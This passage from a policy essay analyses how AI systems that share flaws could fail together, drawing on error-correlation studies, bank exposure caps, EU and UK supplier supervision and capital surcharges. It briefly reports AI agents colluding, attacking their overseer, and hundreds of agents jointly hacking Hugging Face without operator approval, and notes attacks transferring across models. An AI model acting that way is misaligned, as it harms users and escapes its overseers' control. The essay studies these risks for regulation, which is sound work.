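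The fleet version makes the same assumption about review and adds a common shock that can cause many agents to act irreversibly at once. Again, a larger fleet does not lower the floor. But reducing the share of agents exposed to the shock lowers it just as much as prevention does, so even within the model, the claim that "only prevention" lowers the floor is true only if prevention includes limits on sharing.

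The assumption about review is the weak point, because it does not hold in Nagaraj and Lee's own first simulation, where reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they check, including irreversible ones. They acknowledge that if review stops a catastrophic act with probability q, the minimum loss is multiplied by 1 − q, and review can partly replace prevention.

In the example above, stopping 90% of catastrophic acts would reduce the expected shortfall from $148,000 to about $15,000, still six times the limit. Review would have to stop more than 98% of them to meet the limit. Two independent reviews that each catch 90% would together catch 99%, which is enough. But two AI reviewers running on the same model may well miss the same acts, in which case the second would add little.

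The difference between review and prevention also depends partly on how the terms are defined. Nagaraj and Lee count mandatory human sign-off on serious medical cases as prevention, because the agent cannot complete the decision alone. If every check before the act counts as prevention, their conclusion is correct but close to a truism, since an irreversible act cannot be undone by a later review.

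How reliable the checks before an act need to be depends heavily on the number of sessions. At its best, review in the first simulation let through a catastrophic act in about 0.066% of sessions. At a million sessions a year, that rate means about 660 irreversible losses. An agent that cannot make large irrevocable payments causes none of these losses, but its operator has to find another way to make legitimate payments of that kind.

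## Evidence that separately tested AI systems share failures

One way to make critical software safer is to have several teams write the same program and let the programs vote on each answer. Voting works best if the programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

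Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They generated programs using five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and kept the 48 that passed 200 test cases. They then ran every program on a million new inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115.

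Many of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Different agents made this mistake, in all three languages. Within each language, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs. The tests were unlikely to catch such a rare fault, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

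Voting still helped because it removed mistakes that only one program made, although it left the shared ones. Groups of three programs averaged 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Language models also miss the same questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). A single-factor model, the kind that bank regulators use for loan losses under the Basel rules, predicted 2.1% when its correlation was set to match that between pairs of AI models. A regulator using this approach would have underestimated how often all the AI models fail together by a factor of about 2.5.

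The sample has only seventeen problems, and Chen puts the factor between 1.7 and 3.4. If the answer key were wrong on a problem, every model would also seem to fail it, and a few such errors would matter with so few problems.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. The models had to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

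The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

Adding judges to the panel cannot raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

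*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

The two studies with the largest samples tested older models. One, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used answers from two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

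*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. The study compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The more capable models still made more similar mistakes. Better models make fewer mistakes overall, so joint failures do not necessarily become more common as models improve, but a second model is less likely to catch the mistakes that remain. The paper also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy, which is a problem for developers who use one model to check another.

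### Hard questions or shared flaws

Random guessing is a weak standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the two leaderboards using a method from educational testing that accounts for each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Garg had also worked on the earlier study. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. Some remained on the larger leaderboard, where the models that still resembled each other tended to have the same origins.

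With this method, a flaw that all the models share looks like a hard question, because the method estimates difficulty from how many models get a question wrong. OpenAI's models seemed almost independent when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but adding other companies' models revealed how much OpenAI's had in common. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell whether the models on the smaller leaderboard are independent or too alike for the method to work.

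The missile program suggests that difficulty explains at least some of the shared failures, because the students' shared mistakes in 1986 were also mostly about geometry.

The cause of shared failures matters more to a regulator for choosing a remedy than for judging the size of the danger, because the models fail together whatever the cause. If they fail simply because a question is hard, a model from another developer will probably miss it too, so the useful check is something other than a language model, such as a measurement or a fixed rule.

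### How much a second developer helps

A hospital might use one company's model to check another's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

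One study tested 15 open-weight models (downloadable by anyone) and used each model's internal activity to judge which claims it accepted. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method of reading the internal activity, the share was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

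The formula helps explain why the benefit is so small. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. The share that both accept would be 4% if their errors were independent, 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% at a correlation of 0.26. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model's error rate falls to 15%, the share is 6.8%. In this example, lowering each model's error rate by five percentage points reduces shared errors more than switching to a different family does.

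That supports stricter tests of individual models, at least for ordinary mistakes. The bank capital debate had a similar result, since larger capital buffers at each bank would have prevented much of the damage from forced sales.

Choosing a diverse set of models can help if they are chosen for differences in behaviour rather than by company. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Answers with a similar structure shrink more. Among 38 models, pairs whose answers were less similar in structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the correlation was modest, averaging −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for dissimilar answer structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of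 equal ability.

Similarity of content is a less useful warning sign. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew attention to how similarly models answer open-ended requests. In its best-known example, metaphors about time from 25 models supposedly fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but there were many rarer images and no second large group. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

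Schaeffer and colleagues add that the original study did not measure how varied people's answers would be. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish the hivemind, though they do not rule it out. Even if it were established, its consequences for safety would be unclear. Tieman and Markou found that, after controlling for structure, models whose answers differed in meaning did not share fewer errors.

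### Attacks and interacting agents

These studies count shared failures on fixed sets of questions or test inputs, but an attacker can keep searching until an input makes a model fail. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes earlier research in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others, more so when their structures were more similar. In the worst cases, the second model got everything wrong. The similarity of the models' gradients, which measure how their outputs respond to small changes, predicted how well an attack would transfer.

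This evidence supports Mehta's concern about jailbreaks that work on several companies' systems. But it does not show how often a jailbreak written for one company's current agents works on another's, which a regulator would need to know.

Other failures come from how agents interact, and can occur even when the agents share no flaw. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides these failures into miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, conflict, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should not. Its case studies include driving agents that fail to coordinate, falsehoods that spread through a network of AI systems, and agents that attack their overseer without being told to.

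Testing one agent on its own would miss most of these problems. Using more kinds of model may not help, because variety that protects against a common flaw could make coordination worse. Similarly, two drivers who follow different conventions about who gives way are in more danger than two who follow the same one.

### Finance as a test case

Finance has the most developed account of how such failures could add up. Cecchetti and colleagues examine which features of AI could worsen five known sources of systemic risk. One is liquidity mismatch, when a firm has promised money on demand but cannot sell its assets quickly. The others are common exposures, links between firms, a lack of substitutes for important services, and leverage, which amplifies booms and busts. The table lists five of the eleven existing AI features they identify.

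| Feature of AI | What could happen | Main sources of risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few providers | Many firms depend on the same provider and cannot easily switch | Links between firms, lack of substitutes |
| Similar models | Firms take similar positions and react alike to news | Common exposures, leverage |
| Speed | Firms all sell before anyone can stop them | Common exposures, links between firms |
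| Excessive trust | Users follow a model blindly, then abandon it together after an error | Common exposures, liquidity mismatches |
| Little data on rare events | Models underestimate the same extreme losses | Common exposures, liquidity mismatches |

Cecchetti and colleagues cite research showing that people are slower to trust an algorithm than a person and quicker to drop it after a mistake. If many investors hold positions that one model recommended, discovering a flaw in that model could set off something like a bank run.

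They link the difficulty of monitoring AI to all five sources of risk, and link concentration and similar models to four each. They acknowledge that these counts do not measure severity. They explain how AI could cause a crisis but do not estimate how likely one is. They also note that uniformity predates AI, since risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks and four suppliers already provide more than half of financial risk management systems.

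Experiments offer some reassurance about one of these concerns, that AI traders will follow each other. In Hansen and Lee's herding test for the Federal Reserve, language models relied on their own information more than finance professionals did. Nagaraj and Lee report that, in the same test, the models ignored what they knew and copied earlier decisions (an "information cascade") in 0–9% of their decisions, compared with roughly 20% for the professionals.

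Other experiments are less reassuring. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes one in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their input. In a simulated market with up to 1,000 agents, optimism spread from agent to agent and inflated bubbles. The survey covers no study that applies standard measures of herding to live trading by agents.

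*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) follows agents from four model families in live markets. It cites a finding by Cho and colleagues that changing how a group of agents is organised controls herding better than telling the agents not to herd.

Less herding would not remove the risk from similar models. The Federal Reserve experiment measured whether traders ignored their private information to follow others. In a real market, thousands of agents running on the same model may read the same news at the same moment and all decide to sell without looking at each other. The survey mentions an experiment in which traders with similar prompts behaved alike.

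### From a shared error to a large loss

Hiring shows how hard it is to measure the harm from correlated decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the worry about monoculture in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it this way: a shared scoring rule can look best to each employer and still leave society worse off, because they all make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% would have got none. But the firms were all filling the same job, and some applicants may have been unsuitable for it, so good models should agree on some of the rejections. Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the worry about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture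 and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it makes every employer more likely to reject the same person.

Benchmarks also leave out timing. They measure how often models miss the same question, but not how often thousands of users face that question at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use different models that all miss the same 5% of questions. If each hospital asks an unrelated question every day, about 50 get a wrong answer on a typical day, and the health system can plan for that. If they all ask the same question each day, all 1,000 get a wrong answer on one day in 20, and none do on the other days. The average is still 50 wrong answers a day, but only the second case is a systemic failure.

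Attacks are the most plausible way for a shared flaw to cause a large loss, because an attacker can choose an input that triggers the flaw and send it to every system that has it. Sudden market news could have a similar effect by accident.

Many agents have failed together in at least one real case. When AI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, hundreds of them worked together to do harm without any operator's approval, and few refused. Tieman and Markou cite the hack to illustrate how near-identical agents can fail together. It is weaker evidence about separately developed models. Because the agents were coordinating, persuasion among them may explain the lack of refusals as well as their shared model does.

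An incident would be stronger evidence if systems from different developers failed on the same trigger at about the same time and together did much more damage than any would have done alone. Investigators would need logs to rule out a fault at a shared supplier or a compromise that spread from one system to the next. They could also replay the trigger through models that were not involved. If those models and human experts handled it correctly, a shared flaw would explain the failures better than the difficulty of the problem would.

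Researchers could look for smaller shared errors in working systems before then, even where nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models whether a claim and its opposite are true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. In the worst case they measured, 37% of the claims that two models accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were. The check cannot detect models that are consistently wrong, so a low score would not show that two systems are independent.

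## Limits on dependence on one borrower, supplier or model

If nobody can undo the harm from a shared fault, it makes sense to limit how much depends on any one borrower, supplier or model. In banking, the Basel Committee's *Large exposures* standard already caps what a bank can lose to any one borrower. The cap is needed because capital requirements alone do not protect a bank against the failure of one large borrower. The formula behind them assumes that every loan is a tiny share of the total.

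### How the cap works

A bank's exposure to a borrower is roughly what it would lose if the borrower failed and repaid nothing. It includes loans, bonds, shares, derivatives and part of any credit the bank has promised but not yet paid out. A guarantee reduces the exposure to the borrower, but the bank must then count the same amount as an exposure to the guarantor.

An exposure counts as large if it is at least 10% of the bank's Tier 1 capital, and the bank must report it to its supervisor. No exposure may exceed 25%. The cap is 15% for one G-SIB's exposure to another, to reduce the risk of contagion between the biggest banks.

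Borrowers that would probably fail together count as one borrower. They may be connected because one controls the other, for example by holding more than half of the votes, or because one would struggle to repay its debts if the other got into trouble. Banks have to look for this second type of connection whenever their exposure to one borrower exceeds 5% of their Tier 1 capital.

Suppose a bank has $5 million of Tier 1 capital, so its cap for any one borrower is $1.25 million. It lends $0.9 million to a maker of car seats and $0.5 million to a carmaker. Each loan is below the cap, but the seat maker gets 60% of its revenue from the carmaker. The bank must therefore treat the two as one borrower, and the total of $1.4 million, or 28% of its Tier 1 capital, exceeds the cap. It could ask an insurer to guarantee $0.15 million, which would bring the total down to the cap but create a small exposure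 to the insurer. It could also keep both loans unchanged by showing its supervisor that the seat maker would find other customers in time.

### What the cap leaves out

The cap applies to each bank separately. Suppose ten banks, each with capital of 5, all lend 1 to the same company. Each exposure is 20% of capital, so all ten banks comply. If the company fails and repays nothing, each bank loses 1. In the earlier example, the same loss set off a spiral of forced sales that wiped out almost all of the ten banks' capital.

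The cap also applies to individual borrowers rather than markets, so a bank may lend to thousands of unconnected homeowners in one city. Open Risk Manual's *Large Exposures Framework* criticises the rule for ignoring the chance that unconnected borrowers default together.

Governments are exempt from the cap, and so are many clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. Most banks depend on both and could hardly replace them, so they would struggle to meet a cap. A clearing house is exempt only if a regulator supervises it.

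Technology suppliers barely count toward a bank's exposures, because exposure measures what others owe the bank. A bank that rents the computers for its payment system may have no exposure to the supplier, even if the bank could not open without it. Here, too, regulators have chosen to supervise a dependence that they cannot easily cap.

### Supervising the shared supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities used these registers to look for suppliers that mattered to the whole system, supported important functions and were hard to replace. After hearing the suppliers' objections, the authorities designated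 19 suppliers as critical in November 2025.

The UK has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. Designation usually starts with a recommendation from a financial regulator, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. The Treasury designated four cloud companies in July 2026 and five more suppliers in November, as Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

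| | EU | UK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The three European supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| Number of suppliers, early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft | The same three, Oracle, Bloomberg, BlackRock |
| What supervisors may do | Demand information, investigate, inspect, make recommendations and, in some cases, impose penalties | Make and enforce rules, investigate, and demand scenario tests, incident reports and outside reviews |
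| Specialist AI developers | None | None |

Google comes closest to being an exception, since it develops the Gemini models and its cloud business is on both lists. Anthropic and OpenAI are on neither. That may change in the EU. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2 said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable. In the UK, a parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to designate major AI suppliers by the end of 2026, but the November additions included none.

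Both regimes cover only services to financial firms, so they do not protect a hospital that uses the same model as a bank. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud companies through their European subsidiaries. Neither regime limits how many firms may rely on one supplier. Both try to make the supplier less likely to fail, which helps, but if it did fail, the damage would be just as widespread.

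### The Amazon outage of October 2025

A failure at one supplier can disrupt many companies. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services in Virginia disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. Amazon traced it to two automated processes that interfered with each other and left a database service without a working internet address. Many other Amazon services relied on that database. Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, counted more than 17 million user reports involving some 3,500 companies.

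User reports measure how widely people noticed an outage, not how much it cost them. The outage is also not a test of whether supervision works, because Amazon was not yet on either list. It does show that a small fault in one place can stop thousands of companies that have no dealings with each other. Supplier failures are not unusual. Suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report on incidents under DORA, according to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*.

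An AI model could fail in the same way, but it could also keep running and give wrong answers. Customers notice a cloud outage at once, but they might not notice a model's errors for weeks.

### What an AI exposure limit could look like

British financial firms increasingly buy the AI they use for their most important work. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that suppliers provided 53% of these systems in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI they bought, compared with 77% for the AI they built.

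Nagaraj and Lee want limits set, before problems occur, on shared dependence on any single foundation model, but they do not suggest a number. A regulator could cap the share of a critical function that runs on one model, require a tested fallback on another, or simply require firms to report which models they depend on.

Suppose a country's hospitals use AI to read 100,000 scans a day. Model A reads 60,000 of them, model B 25,000 and model C 15,000. If a model fails, doctors can read up to 30,000 of its scans a day by hand. If A's developer has to withdraw it because of a dangerous flaw, 30,000 scans a day go unread.

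A national cap of 30% per model would eliminate the shortfall, but the country would need at least four good models. A cap on each hospital would be easier to enforce but less effective. If each hospital could send at most half of its scans to one model, all of them could still send half to A. A would then read 50,000 scans, and withdrawing it would leave 20,000 unread. The bank rule has the same gap, since ten banks can each comply and still all depend on one company. A national cap is harder to enforce because no hospital controls A's national share, and someone would have to decide which hospitals must switch.

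With fallbacks, A could keep its 60% share, as long as other models could handle its 30,000 scans. Suppose every hospital names B as its fallback and tests the switch successfully. If B has the computing capacity for only 10,000 extra scans, the hospitals will be 20,000 scans short when they all switch on the same day. Separate tests would not reveal the shortfall, because each one uses only a little of B's spare capacity.

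Fallbacks also help only when someone knows that the model has failed. If A misreads 1% of its scans and nobody notices, it makes 600 mistakes a day at its current share and 300 under the 30% cap. The cap limits the damage from any one flaw, but it does not reduce the average number of mistakes if the other models are just as likely to have flaws.

A reporting duty should come first, even though it does less by itself, because a regulator needs to know each model's share to set a sensible cap or check the fallbacks. British financial firms will have to give regulators more detail about their suppliers from 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

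A hospital that buys scanning software may not know which foundation model is inside it. The Basel rule addresses a similar problem in banking. A bank that invests in a fund must identify the borrowers behind any sizeable part of its investment. It must treat all the sizeable exposures it cannot identify as loans to a single "unknown client", subject to the same cap as any other borrower. An AI rule could likewise count all undisclosed models as one model. Customers would then have a reason to insist that vendors tell them which models they use.

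The trade association techUK would prefer financial firms to have more choice and control over their AI suppliers. More choice would make switching easier but might not spread the risk, because firms could all choose the same model.

### Would a second model help?

One objection is that models sold under different brands may be similar. Developers train on similar data with similar methods, and pairs of models from different families accept almost as many of the same false claims as pairs from the same family. Developers may also rely on the same infrastructure. In the 2024 edition of the UK survey, the top three suppliers in each category accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named and 73% of the cloud providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*.

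On the day the EU published its list of critical suppliers, an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, cut users off from both ChatGPT and Claude. A bank that used one as the fallback for the other could have lost both. Cloudflare was not on the list. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) suggests that supervisors could reach unlisted companies like this by examining how the designated suppliers choose their subcontractors.

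Under the bank rule on connected borrowers, banks count borrowers as one if they rely on the same source for most of their funding and could not replace it. A regulator could similarly count two AI models as one when planning for outages if neither can run without the same cloud provider, and when planning for flaws if both are built on the same base model. Shared training data and methods would be harder to account for, because developers rarely disclose them in enough detail.

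A cap could also push users from the safest model to a less safe one. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year and model B has a 3% chance, independently of A. If A reads all 100,000 scans, its failure leaves 70,000 unread per day, so the expected shortfall is 1% of that, or 700. If each model reads half, both are very unlikely to fail, but there is almost a 4% chance that one fails and leaves 20,000 unread. The expected shortfall is then about 810, so the hospitals would do better to stay with A.

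If doctors could read 40,000 scans by hand, the split would instead be better. The expected shortfall would be about 410 with the split and 600 with A alone, because doctors could cover most of the work when one model failed. But if B also failed in half of the cases where A failed, the expected shortfall with the split would rise to 600.

So the case for a cap depends on which model is safer, how independent the models are, and how much work people can take over. People's spare capacity will probably shrink as hospitals rely more on AI. The 70,000th unread scan also counts the same as the first in these averages. If a total failure does disproportionate harm, splitting the work between models looks better than the averages suggest.

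A second model costs money too, because the hospital has to test it, secure it and adapt its instructions to it. It also gives attackers another way in. A fallback that staff rarely use may be out of date by the time they need it. Form3, a payments company on the UK list, avoids that problem by running its services on several clouds at once, so its alternatives are in constant use.

These costs are a good reason to confine any requirement to critical functions. Only about 7% of the AI systems in the 2026 UK survey were in the highest category of importance. The fallback could also be older software or trained staff instead of another foundation model. These may be slower, but they are less likely to share the model's flaws.

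## Capital surcharges for systemic banks, and what AI developers could hold instead

Caps and fallbacks limit the damage when a widely used supplier fails. Regulators can also require such a supplier to make failure less likely. They do this with the biggest banks through the G-SIB surcharge, which is extra capital on top of the 7% that every bank must have.

### Why a bigger bank has to be safer

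The surcharge is meant to equalise banks' expected damage, which is the chance that a bank fails multiplied by what its failure would cost everyone else. Suppose an ordinary bank has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and its failure would cost the economy $10 billion. Its expected damage is $100 million a year. A larger bank has the same capital ratio and the same 1% chance of failing, but its failure would cost $40 billion. Its chance of failing would have to fall to 0.25% for its expected damage to match the ordinary bank's.

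How much capital this takes depends on how quickly the chance of failure falls as capital grows. If each extra percentage point halves that chance, the larger bank needs two more points, or 9% instead of 7%. A bank whose failure would do eight times the ordinary damage needs three more points, and one whose failure would do sixteen times the damage needs four. The halving is an assumption for this example. Regulators have to estimate the real relationship from past losses, and losses large enough to sink a big bank are rare.

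### How regulators score a bank

Regulators cannot observe the cost of a failure that has not happened, so they use a score instead. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the American surcharge, sets out the basic method, which uses five equally weighted categories.

| Category | What raises the score |
| --- | --- |
| Size | Total exposures |
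| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms |
| Substitutability | Payments, custody and other services that customers would struggle to replace |
| Complexity | Derivatives, trading securities and assets that are hard to value |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad |

In each category, a bank's score is its share of a worldwide total, in hundredths of a percent. A bank with 4% of the total for size scores 400. If it scores 350, 300, 250 and 200 in the other categories, its overall score is the average, 300, which means it accounts for about 3% of the worldwide totals.

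| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
| --- | --- |
| Below 130 | None |
| 130–229 | 1% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Each further 100 points adds another percentage point. The bank in the example has a 1.5% surcharge, so with risk-weighted assets of $1 trillion it needs another $15 billion of capital. If it falls short, it has to limit dividends and bonuses.

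The score has two gaps that matter for AI. The rule caps the contribution of substitutability at 100 points, so a firm that processed all of the world's payments but did little else would owe no surcharge. Substitutability is the category closest to many customers' dependence on one AI model. The score also leaves out how closely a bank's assets resemble those of other banks. Ten mid-sized banks that had all made the same loans could fail together without any of them owing a surcharge. The surcharge addresses the damage one bank could do by itself, but Borio thought common exposures had done more harm.

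### Shrinking for one day a year

The surcharge jumps from one band to the next. It is 1.5% of risk-weighted assets at a score of 329 and 2% at 330, so a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets must hold $5 billion more capital if its score rises by that one point. Many of the inputs to the score are measured on a single day, December 31.

Suppose a bank scores 339 and holds 6% of the world's privately traded derivatives. Such derivatives are one of three equally weighted indicators in the complexity category, so they add 600/15 = 40 points to the bank's score. If the bank gets rid of a quarter of these contracts by December 31, its score falls by 10 points to 329, which puts it in the lower band, and it can rebuild its position in January.

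Banks do seem to behave this way. The Federal Reserve cites several studies in which some G-SIBs reported lower figures at year end than at other times. In one of them, Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) found that American G-SIBs cut their derivatives at year end by more than other banks did. Shrinking at year end can also disrupt some financial markets, which puts a little strain on the system the rule is meant to protect.

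The proposed remedy is for American G-SIBs to report daily averages for positions they can easily trade away, such as derivatives, and monthly averages for those harder to value or move. An AI regulator would need something similar, because a developer could switch off an agent's riskier permissions for the day of an assessment.

The surcharge may still have worked despite the gaming. A 2021 evaluation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among large economies, concluded that the "too big to fail" reforms had made big banks more resilient and that their benefits exceeded their costs, though obstacles to winding up a failing bank remained. The evaluation covered the surcharge together with other reforms, and ordinary capital requirements rose over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the surcharge.

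### The surcharge in late 2026

The Financial Stability Board updates its list of G-SIBs every year. The 2026 list, published on November 25, has the same 29 banks as the year before. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the list, reports that JPMorgan Chase is alone in the 2.5% surcharge band, with five banks at 2%, seven at 1.5% and sixteen at 1%. The average surcharge is about 1.3%. BNP Paribas moved up a band and Japan's MUFG moved down.

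American banks often face a higher surcharge than this because they also calculate a second score and must meet whichever surcharge is higher. The second score replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term borrowing in financial markets, the kind of funding that lenders withdrew in 2008. For the other four categories, it multiplies dollar amounts by fixed numbers instead of dividing them by a worldwide total. The average American surcharge was 2.7% in 2026, compared with 1.4% under the international method, according to *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* by the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest American banks. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that six banks face higher surcharges at home than under the international rules.

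The gap has grown because the two scores treat growth differently. If every bank doubles in size, each bank's share of the worldwide total stays the same, and so does its international score. Its American score rises, because every part except short-term funding doubles. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined American scores of the eight US G-SIBs rose by 18%, while their combined international scores fell by 3%.

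The Federal Reserve thinks much of this rise has nothing to do with risk, since a bank of a given size matters less in a larger economy. In March 2026 it proposed dividing most of the fixed numbers by 1.2 and then lowering them each year in line with economic growth. Opponents want higher surcharges because they think the failure of such large banks would now do the economy more harm. Linking the score to the economy is at least better than linking it to other banks, because the banks' worldwide shares would not rise if they all outgrew the economy together.

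Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) puts the average surcharge under the proposal at 2.3% and says it would rise in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, which would make the cliffs much smaller. *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade* cites the central bank's projection that the proposal would reduce surcharge capital by 10%, while only updating the fixed numbers for growth would reduce it by 2.4%.

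Banks can disagree over a single term in the formula. A bank's score for short-term funding is currently the amount of that funding divided by the bank's risk-weighted assets, multiplied by 350. Suppose two banks each have $100 billion of this funding, but one has risk-weighted assets of $1 trillion and the other $400 billion. The first scores 35 and the second 87.5. The proposal would remove the division, so the two banks would score the same. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about this change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. AI developers would have just as much reason to lobby over the details of a formula that applied to them.

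The change was close to final in early December. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected to complete the broader capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the surcharge should follow "shortly", but gives no date.

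### A counterpart for AI developers

Mehta proposes a tier of "systemically important AI institutions", modelled on the G-SIBs. It would cover developers whose failure or compromise would affect the whole AI sector because of what their models can do, how much computing power they control, or how many other products rely on them. It could also include major computing providers. A developer in the tier would face stricter requirements based on its overall footprint rather than any single model. Mehta does not give a scoring method like the one for banks, so officials would have to decide case by case who belongs.

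Three measures would determine how strict the requirements are. Mehta would apply them first to developers' internal models, which are often their most capable and mostly fall outside rules for products.

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the effective computing power used to train the model, in arithmetic operations. A is its autonomy, scaled from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, measured against the most widely deployed model. Because the three are multiplied, a powerful model in a sealed environment would score close to zero. Mehta therefore sets a minimum R for the most capable models and calls for rescoring a model whenever its reach changes.

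Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have attacked the model to find faults:

CRTH = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ.

For each group of testers i, h is the number of hours, ι is a weight for independence from the developer, and α is a weight for access. Testers who can examine the model's internals get an α of 1.0. Those who can retrain it get 0.7, those who can only send it requests at a high rate get 0.4, and those with ordinary access get 0.2. The weights are placeholders until a pilot can calibrate them.

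The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations. Evaluators would give the model hostile prompts and long tasks, and record whether it still refused harmful requests, followed its rules and used its tools with restraint. Mehta does not give a formula for combining these results into a score.

### An example with all three measures

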